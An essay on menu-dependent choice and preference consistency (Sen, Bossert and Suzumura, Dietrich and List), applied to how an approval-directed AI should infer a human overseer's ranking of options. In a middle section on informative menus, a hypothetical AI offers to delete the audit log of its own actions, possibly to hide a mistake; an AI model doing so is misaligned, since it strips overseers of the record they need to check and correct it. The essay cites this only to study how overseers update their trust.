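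Now suppose the AI starts with the full menu. She chooses patching, and the AI infers by alpha that she would also choose it from {W, P} and {P, R}. That leaves only {W, R}, from which she chooses waiting, so the AI stops with the ranking P, W, R. Both rankings satisfy all the axioms, and the AI never finds a contradiction because it skips the question that would reveal one. The question it asks first therefore determines whether it ends up waiting or patching.

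RLHF has a similar limitation, because a reward model's scores already impose a ranking on inconsistent judgements. Prescriptive alignment offers a justification for this, but developers still have to decide which conflicting judgements the ranking should preserve.

Rodemann and colleagues support their case with an experiment on text generation, which does not settle this question. They compared two ways of choosing each next word in a language model's output. One method scored higher on a formula for coherence and variety, and the other scored higher on resemblance to human writing. Human evaluators preferred the first method for coherence, by 66% to 34%. This shows that copying human writing is not always the best way to please human readers. But the formula was not an axiom of rational choice, and the experiment still relied on observed human judgements to determine which method was better.

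### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues question where the corrected ranking is supposed to come from. If it is the person's own, some process in her mind must be able to produce it, and must produce the same complete ranking in every context. Advocates of purification describe what interferes with this process, such as inattention or a lack of self-control, but not the process itself. Infante and colleagues argue that these advocates are in effect imagining an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

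Infante and colleagues find no psychological basis for such an agent. The nearest candidate is the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic responses. But reflective thinking evolved later than the automatic system and seems mainly to help it with difficult problems. There is no obvious reason to expect reflective thinking to produce a complete ranking by itself.

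They illustrate the objection with a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. A version of Joe with perfect attention, memory and self-control, and complete knowledge of both foods' effects, might still find that his reasons do not settle whether the pleasure of the cake outweighs the benefits of the fruit. If he also feels drawn to whatever is at the front, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. His choices would then depend on the display even though he has made no errors. He could invent a ranking to be consistent, but it would not be one that Joe had all along.

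They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell an identical product at different prices, a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because price gives a ranking that does not depend on the customer's judgement. The software overseer's choice could be like this if she cared only about, say, how many hours the software was down. It is more like Joe's if she must also weigh the risk of a hasty repair against a night of errors.

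Defenders of purification can reply that they do not need an inner agent, because they can define the corrected ranking as the consistent one that requires the fewest changes to the person's actual judgements, whatever process produced them. (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'*, a response to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.) This definition avoids the psychological objection but does not help with the software overseer. Correcting either of her two conflicting verdicts takes a single change, so the two possible rankings are tied.

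A better reply is that the overseer can make the correction herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects looked at their own conflicting choices and revised them, so the researchers did not have to guess what an ideal reasoner would choose. An AI that asked its overseer to revise her conflicting approvals in the same way would be following a real person's judgement.

It is less clear that people who revise their choices are recovering a ranking they already had. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people on a different axiom, independence, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This participant seems to have used the rule to settle close calls, perhaps forming a preference in the process. The experiment also tested reflective thinking.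 Among people who scored below average, 36% changed their choices to fit the axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those who scored above average, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped the axiom. If revising choices about independence brought people closer to what a better reasoner would choose, we would expect the better reasoners to side with the axiom more often, but they did so less often.

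### Which verdict should the AI correct?

People can agree that two judgements are inconsistent without knowing which one is wrong. Infante and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had been given a mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, but we cannot infer from it whether the first figure is too low or the second too high.

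The experiments on IIA leave the same question open. A subject who took the $6 lottery from the pair and the $10 lottery from all three could become consistent by changing either choice, and Nielsen and Rehbeck count both changes as corrections. In the original design, one choice from a pair could conflict with choices from several sets of three lotteries. Bayle and colleagues noted that this left unclear which choice to revise, and altered the lotteries so that each conflict involved one pair and one set of three, but a subject could still revise either choice.

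For the software overseer, there is a plausible story on each side. The rewrite may have misled her by making the patch look like a sensible compromise. Then the choice from the pair shows her true ranking, and the AI should wait on both menus. Or the rewrite may have reminded her that the fault was serious enough to deal with tonight, which she had overlooked when her only alternative to waiting was a quick patch. Then the choice from all three is the sound one, and the AI should patch on both menus. (As Tyson's result showed, we cannot explain her choices by saying that the longer menu just made her overlook her preference for waiting.)

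A detailed theory of the mistake could show which of these stories is right. Infante and colleagues describe one by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which buyers pay too much attention to the features of a product that differ most from the average on the menu. Adding a rewrite to the menu would change the average cost and risk, and therefore which features of the patch stand out. With enough of the overseer's choices, an economist could estimate how much weight she would give each feature without this distortion, and calculate a ranking from those weights. Both of her verdicts might turn out to be distorted. But the model assumes that she has constant underlying weights, and Infante and colleagues think this assumption itself needs proof.

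Savage thought that a person must resolve such a conflict by reflection, and that deduction would usually help little. The AI could therefore show the overseer both verdicts and ask her which she wants to change, and why. If she says the rewrite distracted her, the AI should wait, and if she says it reminded her of something important, the AI should patch. She might also decline to change either verdict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects left about a fifth of their conflicts with IIA in place. Tiredness may explain some of these, but an overseer could also stand by both verdicts because she thinks the rewrite gives her a good reason to patch.

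## The view that approval can reasonably depend on the menu

The economist Amartya Sen would defend an overseer who stands by both verdicts. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) called the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent by themselves "essentially confused" because, he argued, nobody can judge their consistency without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

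His argument starts from the point that contradictions hold between statements, such as "waiting is better than patching" and "patching is better than waiting". Approvals are acts, so approving waiting from one menu and patching from another is not in itself a contradiction. The two approvals conflict only if each implies the corresponding statement, and that depends on why the overseer gave them. If she cares only about what happens to the software, alpha is a reasonable requirement. But if she also cares about something that changes with the menu, satisfying alpha could require her to act against her own aims.

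Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, finds two claims in Sen's paper. The first is that every formal consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. The second is that such a condition binds people only under assumptions about what they prefer. The second claim could be true even if the first were false, because we might need to know people's preferences to see that an apparent exception is not a real one.

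The table gives four cases that seem to be exceptions. The voter follows a rule that Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu studied in 1999, and the other cases are Sen's.

| Case | Choice from the smaller menu | Choice from the larger menu |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit at a dinner | Nothing, from {nothing, apple} | An apple, from {nothing, apple, second apple} |
| An invitation | Tea, from {tea, stay away} | Stay away, from {tea, stay away, cocaine} |
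| A moderate voter | Left, from {far left, left, centre} | Centre, from {far left, left, centre, right, far right} |
| Newspapers | No paper, from {no paper, official paper} | Official paper, from {no paper, official paper, dissident paper} |

### A norm about what one may take

Let x be taking nothing, y taking an apple, and z taking another apple just as nice. Bossert and Suzumura quote Sen's example of a dinner guest whose choices are

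C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

The guest chooses y from all three options, so alpha requires her to choose it from {x, y}, but she doesn't. She likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. Neither choice is a mistake. If she took y from {x, y}, she would be rude, and if she declined it when all three options were available, she would go without an apple for no reason.

A similar rule would explain all four of the software overseer's approvals. Suppose her company requires a second signature for the most extensive repair on any list, and none of her colleagues is awake. She thinks patching is better than waiting. When the menu is {W, P}, patching is the most extensive repair, so she has to wait. When rewriting is also listed, the rule applies to rewriting instead, so she can approve the patch. The rule also leads her to wait when the menu is {W, R} and to patch when it is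 {P, R}.

Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a list of forbidden choices, each pairing a menu with an option that may not be taken from it. In their model, people choose from the permitted options according to a fixed ranking. In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009), Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu object that people break norms when they have enough reason to. A guest who has not eaten a mango for five years might take the last mango, even though he would leave the last pear. The overseer might likewise ignore the signature rule if the fault were exposing customers' records. To predict her approval, the AI would need to know how much the rule matters to her as well as what it forbids.

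Developers could also tell the AI the rule directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises methods that learn a reward from human judgements for assuming that preferences are independent of context and of other people. It proposes that AI systems with a narrow job should follow normative criteria specific to their task, context or role. The signature rule is one such criterion, and it is much easier to state than to infer from approvals.

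### What a list reveals

In Sen's second example, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but stays away if the acquaintance also offers cocaine:

C({tea, away}) = {tea} and C({tea, away, cocaine}) = {away}.

This also violates alpha, since staying away is chosen from the larger menu and rejected from the smaller one. Sen says the menu has epistemic value, meaning it provides information about the situation.

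Bossert and Suzumura explain the choices by separating options from their consequences. The guest ranks tea in a drug-free house first, then staying home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, and taking cocaine last. If the acquaintance offers only tea, the house may well be drug-free, and the guest thinks the visit is worth the risk. The offer of cocaine rules that out, so the guest stays home. The offer changes the guest's beliefs about what accepting tea will lead to, but not the guest's ranking of the consequences.

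An AI's list of options can be informative in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a server is running out of space, and the AI offers to compress old files or call an engineer. The overseer approves compressing the files. If the AI had also offered to delete the audit log of its actions, she would have called the engineer instead.

Some invented numbers show why this can be reasonable. Suppose that calling the engineer is worth 0 to her, and that letting the AI compress the files is worth 10 if the AI is trustworthy and −40 if it is not. She should then let it compress the files if the chance that it is untrustworthy is below 20%. Before seeing the list, she puts that chance at 5%. She also thinks that a trustworthy AI would offer to delete the log 2% of the time, and an untrustworthy one 40% of the time. If the offer appears, the chance that the AI is untrustworthy becomes

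(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.51.

If the offer does not appear, the chance falls to about 3%. The expected value of compressing the files is therefore about 8.4 with the short list and −15.6 with the long one.

The calculation depends on how the list came about. If a colleague had told the AI to list every command the server accepts, the overseer would learn nothing about the AI from the deletion option and should still approve compressing the files. The AI could also alarm her without offering the deletion, for example by saying that it had considered deleting the log to hide a mistake.

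Menus can also be reassuring. Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell a story that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, in which a customer orders fish when the only other dish is steak. When he hears that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and fried snails, he switches to steak, because in his experience only good restaurants serve those dishes, and he trusts a good restaurant to cook steak well.

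### Position within a range

The moderate voter wants the candidate in the middle, and who that is depends on who is running. A score given to each candidate without regard to the rest of the menu could not capture this preference.

Fairness can also depend on the range of options. In another of Luce and Raiffa's examples, an arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the best result it could have had. Suppose an AI divides computing time between teams A and B, and the overseer wants to keep the larger of the two shortfalls as small as possible.

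| Hours for A and B | Shortfalls with all four divisions available | Shortfalls if 0 and 20 is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 10 |
| 15 and 5 | 5 and 15 | 5 and 5 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 0 |
| 0 and 20 | 20 and 0 | Unavailable |

With all four divisions available, she approves 10 hours for each team. Without the last one, she approves 15 hours for team A and 5 for team B, which violates alpha. The change is defensible if team B has no use for more than 10 hours, because the team then gives up less by accepting a small share. It is much harder to defend if the AI left the last division off the list, because team B would lose five hours only because of that omission.

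### The freedom to refuse

In the newspaper example, which Baccelli takes from a 1997 article by Sen, a reader chooses the official paper when a dissident paper is also available. If the dissident paper disappears, he reads nothing, because he does not want anyone else to choose for him. Sen's 1993 paper has a similar example, in which the point of fasting is clearer when one could eat well than when the only alternative is to go half-hungry.

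An overseer could have the same concern. She might approve a supplier from an AI's list of three, but refuse the same supplier if the only alternative were to buy nothing. She would object that the AI had already made the decision. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish AI systems that respect human agency from those that win compliance by shaping what people want. The overseer has nothing against the supplier, but would refuse it to protect her agency.

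### Outcomes that include the choice

In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen gave a general account of cases like these. A culmination outcome is what someone ends up with, such as an apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes how it came about, for instance that the guest took the last apple from a shared basket. People who care about comprehensive outcomes can have good reason to treat the same culmination outcome differently depending on how it came about. One of Sen's examples is a guest at a garden party who would enjoy the most comfortable chair and would sit in it if the host led him there, but would not rush to claim it.

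Approval can vary even when the menu stays the same. Jullien (2013), in *Intentional apple-choice behaviors*, imagines a guest called Mike who can have either the last apple or nothing. He accepts the apple if the host hands it to him, but leaves it if he would have to take it himself. He refuses it if a drunken guest holds it out while shouting "to hell with good manners". A table matching menus to choices would need two different entries for the same menu.

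For approval-directed AI, it matters who acts. An overseer might be glad if her team received a larger budget, but would not approve of an AI awarding it. If developers show raters only the results of actions, the raters cannot convey this difference to the AI.

Sen represents such concerns by letting the preference relation vary with the menu and the chooser. He keeps the options the same across menus, because if an apple on one menu counted as a different option from the same apple on another, no choice could violate alpha.

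He also distinguishes menu dependence from framing. In a framing effect, people choose differently because someone has described the same decision in a different way. An overseer might approve a data transfer with a 90% chance of success and reject it when the AI describes it as having a 10% chance of failure. Adding a rewrite to the menu changes what she can decide, so she may have a reason to respond to it. (Reordering the same three repairs would be only a change of framing.)

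### Consistent choices from a changing ranking

If people can reasonably rank options differently on different menus, their choices may not reveal when they do. Theorem 3.1 of Sen's 1997 article shows that if someone's preferences are the same on every menu, a single preference relation can explain all her choices, but that a single relation can sometimes also explain the choices of someone whose preferences change with the menu.

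Consider another overseer, who faces the same three repairs.

| Menu | Her ranking on that menu | She approves |
|---|---|---|
| {W, P} | W, P | W |
| {W, R} | W, R | W |
| {P, R} | P, R | P |
| {W, P, R} | W, R, P | W |

She might reason that if the team can wait, only a thorough job is worth doing tonight, so she ranks rewriting above patching. If the team can't wait, she wants the errors to stop as soon as possible, so she prefers the patch. Her approvals satisfy alpha and beta, and the fixed ranking W, P, R explains all of them. But when all three options are available, that ranking puts her second and third choices in the wrong order.

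An AI that always took her first choice would never go wrong because of this. But a language model trained by RLHF usually produces a range of responses, including some that don't score highest, and the scores affect how often each appears. Developers may also ask people to rank several responses and then split the rankings into pairwise comparisons. From this overseer's full ranking, they would record that she prefers rewriting to patching, although she would approve patching if those were the only two options. Perfectly consistent approvals therefore don't prove that an overseer has a fixed ranking.

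### Has the overseer only learned something?

A defender of alpha could reply that in these examples people learn something new from the larger menu. Alpha would then still hold for anyone who already knew all the relevant facts.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues provide a way to test this reply. They say that in some cases the menu supplies information relevant to a criterion that one can state without mentioning the menu, such as the tea guest's wish to avoid drug users or the diner's wish for a well-cooked steak. In other cases the criterion itself refers to the menu, as does the rule against taking the last fruit of its kind. If the tea guest already knew about the cocaine, being offered it would not change the guest's choice. But the dinner guest can already see what is in the basket, and she still takes an apple only if there is another one.

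Baccelli makes a related objection to the tea example. Suppose the acquaintance offers tea and cocaine first, and then only tea. The guest now knows about the cocaine and stays away both times, which is consistent with alpha. The same would happen if the guest saw both menus together, or could go back and change the first choice. A choice function doesn't record the order in which people see menus, so Baccelli doubts that the example is a real exception to alpha.

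One could answer that "would approve" refers to what the overseer would approve if each menu were the only one she ever saw. On that reading, the tea choices do violate alpha, but because she knows less in one case than in the other, and a single ranking of consequences explains both choices. Order also affects training data in practice. If people judge many lists from the same AI, one alarming list could make them warier of every later one, even those with nothing alarming on them.

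The reply only partly answers the other two cases. A voter may be learning from the menu if he uses the range of candidates to work out which policies are sensible, but if he wants a compromise among the people actually standing, he would choose the middle candidate even with full information. The newspaper reader also still has a reason to refuse the official paper, though it may depend less on the menu than on how the menu came about. He might read the official paper without complaint if the dissident one had closed for lack of readers. Baccelli suggests that the reader's real preference is between menus, since he would rather have the dissident paper available, and that this preference satisfies alpha. That seems right about what the reader values, but he still refuses the official paper when it is the only one left.

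The difference between information and norms affects what the AI should do for the software overseer. Suppose she approves patching from the full menu, and the AI then finds that a rewrite is impossible. If the signature rule explains her approvals, the AI should wait, because patching is now the most extensive repair on the list. But perhaps she approved patching because the AI usually suggests a rewrite only when a fault is serious. In that case the AI should still patch, because the fault is just as serious when a rewrite is impossible. Both explanations fit her four approvals, so the AI cannot tell from them whether to wait or patch.

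### Reversals without a reason

Sen's argument shows that breaking alpha can be reasonable, but not that it always is. The hardest cases for his argument are decoy effects, in which adding a plainly inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The $7 lottery in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could act as this kind of decoy. Subjects learned nothing new from it about the other two lotteries, and it is hard to think of a norm that would make it relevant.

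Jullien reports that Sen requires people's reasons to hold up under their own careful scrutiny and to be fit for public discussion. Sen's defence therefore does not cover a reversal that the person herself takes back. Most of the subjects' reversals seem to fall outside it, since the subjects usually changed their choices once they saw the conflict.

The conflicts that subjects left in place are harder to interpret. Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that a violation proves neither that someone is irrational nor that she has a hidden reason. People can have any number of concerns that an observer has left out of the description of the options, so the observer can say at most that the choices are incoherent if that description includes everything the person cares about.

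This makes Sen's position hard to refute with choices alone, and people can invent reasons after the fact. But a stated reason often implies what someone would choose in other situations. If the signature rule explains the software overseer's approvals, she should approve patching even from {W, P} once a colleague is awake to sign, whereas a decoy effect should not depend on whether a colleague is awake. An AI could therefore ask her for a reason and check it against her approvals in new cases.

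Consistency tests can still help find the cases to ask about. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, Sen (2012) accepts that there are practical reasons for using such conditions, although he thinks nobody can justify or even interpret them without an external reference. Economists now apply them to AI as well. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI that may misinterpret a menu before recommending an option from it, and work out when its recommendations are fully rational. They warn that more than one preference may explain the same recommendations, so an AI can pass a consistency test without sharing its user's preferences. An AI can also fail such a test while serving its user well. To advise Sen's dinner guest well, it would have to recommend an apple when there are two in the basket and nothing when there is one.

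## The view that finer descriptions restore a fixed target

A defender of consistency can also reply to Sen that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts. On this view, the dinner guest never picks an option from a large menu and rejects that same option from a smaller one. Her choices look inconsistent only because the economist called both options "apple". If the same is true of the software overseer, she may have a fixed ranking of her options after all, once they are described more fully.

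### Describing the options more fully

Neumann (2007) makes this reply in *Choosing and Describing*, using the example of someone who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Offered a small and a medium piece, this person takes the small one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large one. Neumann argues that the description "the medium piece" leaves out whether a larger piece is on the plate, which is crucial to the choice. Including this feature turns the medium piece into two different options, which removes the inconsistency.

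Neumann would add to an option's description only the facts needed to apply a decision rule, not the rule itself. The description could include "the largest piece on the plate" but not "the rude piece", which already contains a verdict. This is convenient for an AI because it can tell from a list of repairs which one is the most extensive, even if it does not know whether the overseer minds.

Suppose the signature rule explains the overseer's approvals, so that she needs a colleague's signature for the most extensive repair on any list. Her four menus then look like this.

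| Menu, described more fully | She approves |
|---|---|
| Wait; patch (most extensive repair listed) | Wait |
| Wait; rewrite (most extensive) | Wait |
| Patch (larger repair listed); rewrite (most extensive) | Patch |
| Wait; patch (larger repair listed); rewrite (most extensive) | Patch |

One ranking fits all four rows. Patching when a larger repair is listed ranks first, and waiting ranks second. Patching when it is the largest repair listed ranks below waiting, as does rewriting, and those two can go in either order.

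She could still violate alpha under these descriptions. If she had approved rewriting from {P, R}, she would have rejected patching, the same option she approved from the full menu. The ranking also applies to menus she has never seen. Suppose a rewrite turns out to be impossible, but the company could replace the whole application (V). On the menu {W, P, V}, patching is again a repair with a larger one listed, so the AI can predict that she would prefer patching to waiting.

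Her judgements of pairs would never reveal the top of this ranking, because patching counts as the smaller repair only when a larger one is also listed, and adding waiting to that list makes three options.

### When every menu makes a new option

Sen treated an option as the same across menus so that choices could still violate alpha. Bhattacharyya and colleagues examine the alternative of labelling every option with the whole menu it comes from. "Patching from {W, P}" and "patching from {W, P, R}" are then separate options, and no menu of labelled options is a subset of another, so no pattern of choices can violate alpha.

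A ranking always exists too. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that each labelled option appears on exactly one menu. We could therefore give every option the overseer approved a score of 1 and every option she rejected a score of 0, and these scores would fit her approvals perfectly. They would fit just as well if she had decided by tossing coins. They would also be useless on a new menu, because she has never judged any of its labelled options.

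Much less than full labelling is enough to excuse choices that seem plainly confused. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, who cares only about his return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" gives him a consistent ranking, with the first at the top and the second at the bottom.

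Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose descriptions that fall between the two extremes. They treat an apple from one basket and the same apple from another as a single option unless the baskets differ in some feature that the chooser's criteria refer to. If no difference between menus matters, this gives the ordinary theory, and if every difference matters, it gives full labelling. They prove that refining the options this way never creates a new violation of alpha or WARP. Adding features can therefore only make the tests easier to pass, and an observer who keeps adding them will always eventually make the choices look consistent.

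### Which differences justify separate options

In 1991, the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. As Filipović reports it, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly.

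If cowardice makes staying at home worse, Maurice can rank two ways of staying at home separately, and his preferences contain no cycle. Herb cannot divide the Fiat option in this way, because the alternative he turned down does not affect his return. Broome also offers a second version of the limit, which lets Herb count two Fiat options but requires him to be indifferent between them. Herb is inconsistent under either version.

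Broome's principle would also rule out redescriptions based on decoys. Some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects may have taken the $10 lottery only because the inferior $7 one was listed beside it. Describing the $10 lottery as "better than another lottery on the list" would make their choices consistent, but its odds and prize are the same on both menus, so under Broome's principle it is the same option on both and the reversal remains an error.

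The difficulty is deciding what makes a preference rational. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. Feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome if it makes the evening worse in a way that counts, but the principle was supposed to settle what counts. If feeling silly is enough, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat is not.

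James Dreier suggested in 1996 that the person's own preferences could settle the matter, including preferences between options that nobody could offer together. An AI could ask the software overseer whether she minds a patch more when it is the most extensive repair on the list. If she has never thought about it and does not care, there is no reason to split patching into two options. Asking would catch reversals caused by inattention, but it would not catch Herb's, because he would say that he cares a great deal.

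The choice between these tests determines whose judgement an approval-directed AI's target contains. Broome's test would require developers to decide which of the overseer's reasons are good ones. Dreier's test leaves that to the overseer, so the AI would also follow her odder concerns.

### Listing what a norm forbids

Bossert and Suzumura leave the options as they are. Their list of forbidden choices, N, contains a pair (S, w) whenever the norm forbids choosing w from the menu S. The options that remain are the admissible ones:

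A(S) = {w ∈ S : (S, w) ∉ N}.

The norm must leave at least one admissible option on every menu. A choice function is norm-conditionally rationalizable if there is a single relation R, read as "at least as good as", such that on every menu S

x ∈ C(S) if and only if x ∈ A(S) and x R y for every y ∈ A(S).

The person chooses the best of what the norm allows, and what she thinks of the forbidden options makes no difference. If N is empty, this is the ordinary theory. Sen had similarly written in 1997 of people who first restrict themselves to permissible options and then look for the best of those, but he did not connect the idea to tests of whether a preference could explain someone's choices.

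In the apple case, the guest takes nothing (x) from S = {x, y} but an apple (y) from T = {x, y, z}, which includes a second apple (z). The norm gives N = {(S, y)}, so

A(S) = {x} and A(T) = {x, y, z}.

The ranking y, z, x explains both choices. From S she takes nothing because nothing else is admissible, and from T she takes her favourite. (If she liked the apples equally, the definition would have her approve either one from T.)

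For the software overseer, the signature rule forbids P on {W, P} and R on the other three menus. That leaves only W on {W, P} and {W, R}, and only P on {P, R}, so her approvals on the pairs follow from the rule alone. On the full menu, the rule allows both W and P, and her approval of P shows that she ranks patching above waiting. None of the four approvals shows where she ranks rewriting, because the rule forbids R wherever it appears.

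Bossert and Suzumura also give a test for whether, given N, some ranking explains her choices. She reveals x to be at least as good as y if she chooses x from a menu on which y is also admissible, and these comparisons can be joined into chains. If chains lead from one admissible option on a menu to every other admissible option on it, the test requires her to choose that option. Choices pass exactly when a complete and transitive ranking explains them. Unlike the earlier theorems for ordinary choice functions, the test needs only the menus on which someone has observed her.

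She could fail this test on {W, P, V}. The rule forbids replacing the application, which leaves W and P, the same admissible options as on {W, P, R}. If she approved waiting this time, either she has no fixed ranking or the AI has the wrong rule.

But the test can rule out a choice function only if N comes from somewhere other than the choices themselves, such as a company handbook. Suppose an observer instead lets N forbid, on each menu, exactly the options the chooser did not choose. Every choice function then passes, with a ranking in which all the options tie.

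The framework cannot cover the hungry guest who takes the last mango despite the norm, but we can fix this by subtracting a penalty for breaking the norm. Suppose the overseer would score waiting at 0.5, patching at 0.6 and rewriting at 0.7 if there were no signature rule, and that breaking the rule subtracts 0.3. Patching then scores 0.3 when it is the most extensive repair on the menu, and rewriting scores 0.4 on all her menus. These scores reproduce her four approvals, even though she thinks rewriting would be the best repair. If the fault were exposing customers' records, waiting might score only 0.1, and she would approve patching from {W, P} without a signature.

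Other cases involve no prohibition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that an arbitrator who compares each party's shortfall does not forbid any particular division. To represent the arbitrator's concern, we need a way to say how each division relates to the others on the menu.

### Letting choices depend on features

In Dietrich and List's model, people see each option as a bundle of properties and rank the bundles. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit. Some belong to the menu or its surroundings, such as whether any chocolate is on offer. Others are relational, such as being the last fruit of its kind in the basket.

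An explanation of someone's choices consists of the properties that matter to them on each menu and a single ranking of property bundles that holds for every menu. If two menus share all their menu properties, the same properties must matter to the person on both. The modeller therefore cannot claim that the person's concerns changed without identifying a menu property that changed them.

One of their characters, Polite Pauline, avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise wants the biggest. Calling a fruit "polite" if it is not the last of its kind, her ranking is

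big and polite, medium and polite, small and polite, big, medium, small.

A guest offered a basket with two small apples and one big banana takes an apple, because taking an apple is polite and taking the banana is not. If one apple is removed, taking either remaining fruit is impolite, so she takes the banana. Her choices of fruit violate alpha, but her ranking of bundles of fruit and politeness has not changed. The ranking can also cover a hungry guest if some impolite bundles rank above polite ones.

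Weak-willed William has the same ranking as Pauline. But the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness, so if someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket of two apples and a banana, he takes the banana. The menu changes what William cares about, whereas for Pauline it changes only which fruits have the properties she cares about. Dietrich and List say that reasonable responses to norms often follow Pauline's pattern and framing effects often follow William's.

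An AI serving William would have to decide whether to follow his politeness or his greed when there is chocolate in the basket. The model describes both equally well. It can also describe a decoy effect either as a constant concern for how many rivals an option beats, or as the result of each rival drawing attention to the respects in which it is worse. A ranking of bundles can therefore be a well-defined target and still contain the person's mistakes.

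Whether the model can fail depends on the list of properties the modeller starts with. Dietrich and List prove that, for a given list, their kind of explanation exists exactly when two conditions hold. The person must treat options with the same properties alike, and she must choose any bundle of properties that her choices have revealed to be at least as good as every other bundle on the menu. If the list includes properties such as "being patching on the menu {W, P}", both conditions hold automatically and we are back to labelling options with their menus.

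Dietrich and List reply that every theory of choice has this weakness, since the ordinary one also becomes impossible to refute if the modeller describes the options finely enough. They compare this with the nineteenth-century astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's attempt to save Newton's theory from Mercury's odd orbit by postulating an unseen planet. This is a fair defence of the model as science, but a developer who needs to know tonight whether to wait or patch still has to settle on a list.

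### How many scores the target needs

If finer description works, the target for an approval-directed AI is a score v(x, f(x, S)), where f(x, S) records the features of the menu S that matter to the overseer's judgement of x. This score is well defined for every option on every menu, and the AI can follow it just as it would follow a score that depended on x alone. How much the AI has to learn depends on f.

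With n options and no menu features, there are n scores. If the whole menu matters, each option needs a separate score for every menu it appears on. Each of the other n − 1 options can be on or off that menu, so there are 2^(n−1) such menus. The total is n × 2^(n−1) scores, or 12 for the three repairs. The table gives the figures for ten options.

| What the score depends on | Formula | Scores for ten options |
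|---|---|---|
| The option alone | n | 10 |
| The option, less a fixed penalty for breaking a known norm | n + 1 | 11 |
| The option and one yes-or-no feature | 2n | At most 20 |
| The option and three yes-or-no features | 8n | At most 80 |
| The option and the whole menu | n × 2^(n−1) | 5,120 |

For twenty options, the last row would be more than ten million and the row for one feature at most 40. Even the 5,120 scores understate the problem, because the overseer's verdict on one menu gives no information about any other. With one feature, each verdict bears on every menu where the same descriptions appear.

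A norm can be simple to state even when it forbids many choices. The overseer could explain the signature rule in one sentence. But if the ten options are waiting and nine repairs, the rule forbids one option on each of the 1,013 menus with at least two options, so Bossert and Suzumura's N would have 1,013 entries.

Describing the options by their properties can save even more. Pauline's six bundles cover a basket of any size, because two medium-sized fruits that are polite to take get the same score, whatever kind they are. This saving depends on her having no preference between a pear and a banana of the same size. If she does prefer one, the AI must add the kind of fruit to the description, and the number of bundles rises again.

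### Who says which features count

The overseer's four approvals fit the signature rule, but they would also fit if she takes a listed rewrite as a sign that the fault is serious, or if she simply leans towards patching when a list has three options. Offering her the menu {W, P, V} would help separate these explanations. If she relies on a listed rewrite as a sign of a serious fault, she would wait, because this menu has no rewrite. The other two explanations both favour patching. If she patches, the AI could add a minor repair, such as restarting the server, to {W, P}. Patching would then be the most extensive of three options, so the signature rule would forbid it, but a leaning towards patching on three-option lists would still favour it.

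Each new menu can eliminate some explanations, but others will always remain, including the one that labels every option with its menu and so fits any pattern of choices. In Schwarz's example, from *Dietrich and List on reasons*, someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which only the colour of the cup matters predicts the same choice. Swapping the cups would expose the error, but only if somebody suspected it. Schwarz complains that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property matter. They could say that a property matters if it is one of the person's reasons, but then we need to know her reasons before we can apply the model.

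Dietrich and List accept that several explanations often fit the same choices. They suggest preferring explanations that use few properties and use the same ones on every menu, though these aims can conflict. An explanation that uses every property on every menu is perfectly stable but implausibly long, while a short one may have to use different properties on different menus. The simpler explanation can also be wrong. The length of the list of options is a simpler property than the extent of each repair, but it would be an implausible reason for leaving a fault until morning.

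They also suggest using evidence other than choices, such as what people say. They expect people to know more about which properties they had in mind than about what made them think of those properties. On that view, the overseer could probably tell the AI that the signature rule mattered to her, but she might not notice that a long list had made her more inclined to act.

Once the AI has a list of features, it must also decide how far to trust that list. Dietrich and List's most cautious method predicts choices only on menus whose options have exactly the same listed features as those on a menu already observed. Their bolder methods cover more menus by ignoring differences in features that do not seem to matter to the person, but Dietrich and List can guarantee the accuracy of these methods only if the person's reasons carry over to the new menus. For example, an overseer might ignore a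 menu's length when it has three options but not when it has thirty.

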